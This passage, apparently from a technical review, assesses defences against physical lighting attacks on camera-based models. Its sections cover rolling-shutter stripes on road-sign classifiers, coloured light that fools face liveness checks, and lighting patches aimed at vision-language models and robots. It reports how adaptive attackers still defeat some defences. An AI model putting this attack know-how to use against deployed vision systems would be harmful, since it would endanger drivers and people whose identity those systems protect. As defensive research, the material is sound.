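Starting each frame at a random moment also seems a weak defence. The mug attack averages over every possible starting point, and the untargeted version of GhostStripe worked at most stripe heights in simulation. Random starts should do more against the targeted version, which has to place its stripes precisely. But that version reads the camera's timing from its cable, so it might follow the changes.

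Exposing the rows in a random order is more promising. When the camera puts the rows back in order, a computed band breaks up into scattered lines. Random stripes had almost no effect on the sign classifier, which suggests that scattered lines would also do little harm, though they would be much finer than those stripes. The exposure order has to change unpredictably from frame to frame, because an attacker could learn a fixed order by buying the same camera. Moving objects would get ragged edges, since neighbouring rows would record them at different times. Guo and colleagues list this defence without testing it, and note that it places new demands on camera makers.

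Some automotive sensors already reduce flicker so that they don't miss LED traffic lights, which switch on and off too fast to see and can be dark during a short exposure. These sensors collect light for at least one full cycle of the lamp, for example with a long exposure in a less sensitive pixel. At 90 Hz, a cycle lasts 11 milliseconds. An exposure that long would span about 370 rows on the camera in the GhostStripe experiment, more than the 300 rows that a stop sign covers at 10 metres, so hardly any stripes should remain. Other designs collect light in short slices spread over the frame, and an attacker who knew their timing might exploit this. Sensors that merge exposures taken one after another may also be vulnerable to the pulses that Domeke and colleagues used to darken pictures. The stripe experiments did not include a sensor designed to reduce flicker.

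An infrared filter blocks both fast and slow attacks with infrared LEDs, but not attacks with visible light. It also prevents the camera from using infrared night vision. Cameras that move the filter aside after dark lose this protection when there is the least other light to mask an attacker's infrared lamp.

### Finding and removing stripes

Köhler and colleagues built a stripe detector from parts of the object detector it was meant to protect. The first layer of that network already responds to edges and simple patterns. The researchers added one more layer with 32 filters, followed by a classifier that labels each frame as clean or attacked. Across four networks, accuracy on 3,560 test frames ranged from 98.8% to 99.6%, with at most 32 missed attacks and 11 false alarms. The detector increased computing time by about 1% or less, so a manufacturer could install it as a software update.

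Eleven false alarms matter for a camera that runs all day. Even if all 3,560 frames had been clean, that would be one in 324, or one every 11 seconds at 30 frames a second. A system could wait for several suspicious frames in a row before it reacts. A larger uncertainty is whether the detector would recognise other stripes. It was trained on laser patterns recorded with a single camera and digitally overlaid on driving videos, and the test patterns came from the same camera. Coloured stripes computed for a lamp look different. An attacker who knew of the detector could also use its output to search for stripes that fool both networks. Köhler and colleagues do not report testing this.

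A simpler check, which compared each frame with the one before and raised an alarm if they differed too much, did much worse. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, it caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of stripe attacks, even in the setting where the stripe attack performed worst. The videos came from moving cars, where successive frames differ anyway, so the check might do better with a fixed indoor camera. On the other hand, the test always compared an attacked frame with a clean one, which happens only when an attack begins. If the stripes then stay in place, both frames contain them, and the check is less likely to notice the attack.

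A defender could also try to remove stripes by using their main weakness, which is that they are uniform from left to right. If $\overline{I}(y)$ is the mean brightness of row $y$ in one colour channel, and $\overline{I_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y)$ is the mean of the same row in an earlier picture without flicker, the correction is

$$I_{\mathrm{corrected}}(x,y) = I(x,y)\,\frac{\overline{I_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y)}{\overline{I}(y)}$$

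The correction is exact only if the lamp lights the scene evenly, the scene has not changed and no pixel has reached its maximum. A lamp close to one object lights the scene unevenly, so the correction darkens the unlit background in the same row. The correction follows from the stripe equation but appears untested against computed stripes.

### Coloured light and trained models

The obvious remedy for a steady tint is to normalise colour, for example by scaling each channel to the same average. This removes an even tint if all three channels still contain usable detail. Under pure red light, the green and blue channels are nearly black, so scaling them up mostly amplifies noise. Normalising also discards real colour differences, which a live-face check may need to tell ink from skin.

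Cao and colleagues tested ten defences against the coloured light of AdvColor, including methods by Mustafa, Xie and Gong and their colleagues, but they do not report a test of colour normalisation alone. They rebuilt the same live-face check with each defence. The scores in the table run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The mixed pictures are the ordinary ones plus versions tinted in five random colours. The last column covers errors on both real and fake faces.

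| Defence | Score on ordinary pictures | Score on mixed pictures | Share of tinted pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing (Mustafa) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 58% |
| Denoising (Xie) | 0.87 | 0.54 | 44% |
| Denoising (ComDefend) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 56% |
| Robustness enhancement (Gong) | 0.97 | 0.62 | 45% |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.56 | 49% |
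| RS | 0.98 | 0.60 | 40% |
| TRADES | 0.87 | 0.50 | 47% |
| ColorAT, designed for coloured light | 0.86 | 0.79 | 19% |

The other two of the ten defences were detectors designed to recognise attacked pictures. DeepDetector scored 0.52 and LID scored 0.71. LID may do better because it looks for inputs whose statistics differ from those of the training data, and a strong tint changes the colours of the whole picture.

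The last row shows ColorAT, an eleventh defence, which Cao and colleagues built themselves. It is adversarial training restricted to the changes a lamp can make. For each small batch of training pictures, the computer finds the one tint that causes the most errors, then adjusts the model to reduce those errors.

Cao and colleagues then attacked the trained model again, and the result shows why adaptive tests matter. ColorAT misclassified only 19% of the randomly tinted pictures, but a new search found a tint that deceived it for 85% of fake faces, down from 100% before the training. The search needed more than 33,000 queries on average, up from 24,315. The matcher recognised the victim in 77% of the pictures that got through, down from 94%, so at most about 65% of fake faces passed the whole system ($0.85 \times 0.77$). The training helped, but an attacker with a copy of the check would still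 usually succeed. The training also lowered the score on ordinary pictures from 0.98 to 0.86.

Training on more varied pictures gave a similar result, stopping most attacks that reused existing tints but few that used newly searched ones. Cao and colleagues took two tints that had deceived the first check on 95% and 83% of pictures, using a real lamp at an angle, and tried them on a model trained with CelebA-Spoof, a collection of 625,537 pictures of 10,177 people. The tints deceived this model on 31.6% and 10.5% of pictures. New tints found by searching deceived it on 98% of 10,000 pictures of prints and screens.

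Rules about how a user takes the picture may protect better than the defences above. Two commercial products accepted few of the coloured prints, which Cao and colleagues partly attribute to requirements outside the live-face model. The photograph had to include the area around the face, which can expose the edges of the paper. One product was also so sensitive to lighting that it often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before checking whether the face was live. Rejecting these pictures requires almost no resources, but it also turns away honest users who are standing under a coloured lamp. Cao and colleagues did not try to defeat these rules, for example with a larger print.

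### Vision-language models and robots

The lighting studies on vision-language models do not report training more robust models, although both the preprint by Liu and colleagues on relit photographs and *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* call for them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are slightly more robust, which would make size a partial defence, but their question-answering results give this little support. Relighting lowered accuracy by 21 points for both LLaVA-1.6, which has 7 billion parameters, and a version of BLIP-2 with 4.1 billion.

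Brighter room lighting may be a cheaper defence, because it makes a patch of torchlight fainter by comparison. In the triangle tests, the attack rarely succeeded when the triangle's opacity was below 0.3 and became much stronger at 0.5, so a fainter triangle of real light should also be less effective. However, opacity doesn't correspond directly to a ratio of light levels, and none of the studies tested a torch in a brighter room.

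The evidence for robots concerns ordinary changes in light. Varied training pictures in *RoboAug*, and probably automatic exposure in Cowling's experiment, helped robot arms cope with unfamiliar or dimmer light. ColorAT's result is a reason not to assume that either would work against an attacker who searches for the most disruptive light.

### Agreement across frames and sensors

Checking several frames helps when the errors differ between frames, but not against GhostStripe, which keeps its stripes steady. Hwang and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy lost to frame-to-frame flicker by shuffling the frames. An attacker who expects shuffling could optimise the flicker over random frame orders, just as Pony and colleagues optimised it over random starting frames. The attacker could then no longer rely on the order of the colours, which accounted for about half of the effect on I3D, but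 the flicker would still disturb the video.

A second camera helps only if the system can tell which one is under attack. Köhler and colleagues note that this is hard, and that a system becomes unsafe if it loses too much good input. Baidu's Apollo driving software gives priority to its telephoto camera when it reads traffic lights, so an attacker could target that one. Detailed maps can confirm permanent signs, but Guo and colleagues consider them expensive to build and update, and they may not cover rural roads.

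### Flashes that test a live face

A defender can also control a light. Some live-face checks make the phone's screen flash a random series of colours and look for the matching reflections on the face. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the light from the screen in two frames, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ the light from an attacker's lamp. If the exposure stays fixed and the face stays still, the difference between the two recorded values at any point is

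$$B_1 - B_2 = g\,t\,r\,\big[(d_1-d_2) + (\ell_1-\ell_2)\big]$$

The room light cancels out, and so does the attacker's lamp if it is steady, because then $\ell_1 = \ell_2$. The difference shows the face as it would look under the flash alone, without the tint that AdvColor depends on. A printed face also reflects the flash, so the check still has to detect that the print is flat, for example from the nose reflecting no more light than the cheeks.

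The same subtraction should expose the reflected face in the Ghost Attack. The tablet shines steadily, so the victim's face cancels out, while the attacker's face behind the glass is lit by the flash and remains in the difference picture. A matcher that used this picture would check the attacker's face instead of the victim's.

If an attacker's lamp changes during the test, $\ell_1-\ell_2$ remains in the result. To imitate the correct response, the attacker would have to read each random colour and respond to it before the next one appears. A bulb that takes half a second to change cannot do this if the flashes are shorter than that. Disrupting the test is much easier, since any strong flicker will do, but the system can respond by refusing entry. The method also needs a screen that is bright compared with the room, so it suits a phone held close to the face and fails in sunlight. Cao and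 colleagues did not test AdvColor against a flash check, and the argument here is based only on the equation.

### Room light that carries a code

Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that used flickering LEDs to put a watermark into unauthorised photographs. Noise-coded illumination, which researchers at Cornell University presented in 2025, uses a hidden signal in the light to show whether someone has edited a video. A lamp in the room varies its brightness very slightly, following a secret code that looks like random noise. Every genuine recording of the scene contains these variations. In simplified form, the value of one pixel in frame $t$ is

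$$V_t = A + S\,(1+\varepsilon c_t)$$

where $A$ is the contribution of other light, $S$ that of the coded lamp, $\varepsilon$ the small strength of the code and $c_t$ its value, which is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often in this example. Multiplying each frame by $c_t$ and averaging over many frames removes everything except $\varepsilon S$. The result, computed for every pixel, is a rough picture of the scene under the coded lamp alone. If a forger has pasted in an object or removed a person, the recovered picture will not match the video.

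A lighting attack would pass this test because the attacker's light falls on the real scene and the video is genuine. The code can reveal a digital attack on the recording, such as a triangle added by computer, but it cannot rule out an attack made through the lighting.

The recovered picture could still be useful, because it leaves out any light that does not follow the code, such as a triangle projected by a torch or a steady tint. A model could compare this picture with the ordinary video. Strong flicker makes the recovery much slower. If the attacker's light varies at random by 60 times as much as the code does, about 360,000 frames must be averaged before the code is ten times as strong as the remaining flicker. That takes more than three hours at 30 frames a second, and the scene would have to stay still throughout. An attacker who learned the code could also match it, and one who took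 over the coded lamp could replace it.

### Tested and untested remedies

| Lighting attack | Remedy with a test | Remedy without a test against the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes within one picture | Global shutter and longer exposure, with real cameras. Stripe detector, on laser patterns added by computer | Random row order, flicker-reducing sensors, stripe removal, signed firmware |
| Flicker from frame to frame | Shuffled frames, on altered video files | Limits on how fast a bulb can change |
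| Steady tint on a printed face | ColorAT, which an adaptive search still defeated for 85% of fake faces | Flash checks, colour normalisation |
| Patches of light against vision-language models | None reported | Varied or adversarial training, brighter room light |
| Changed lighting against robots | None against a deliberate attack | Varied training, automatic exposure |

Attacks that use the fastest flicker have the most dependable remedies, because a global shutter or a long exposure keeps the stripes out of the image given to the model. Slowly changing or steady light affects the image at every camera setting that still produces a usable picture, so the model has to be robust to it.
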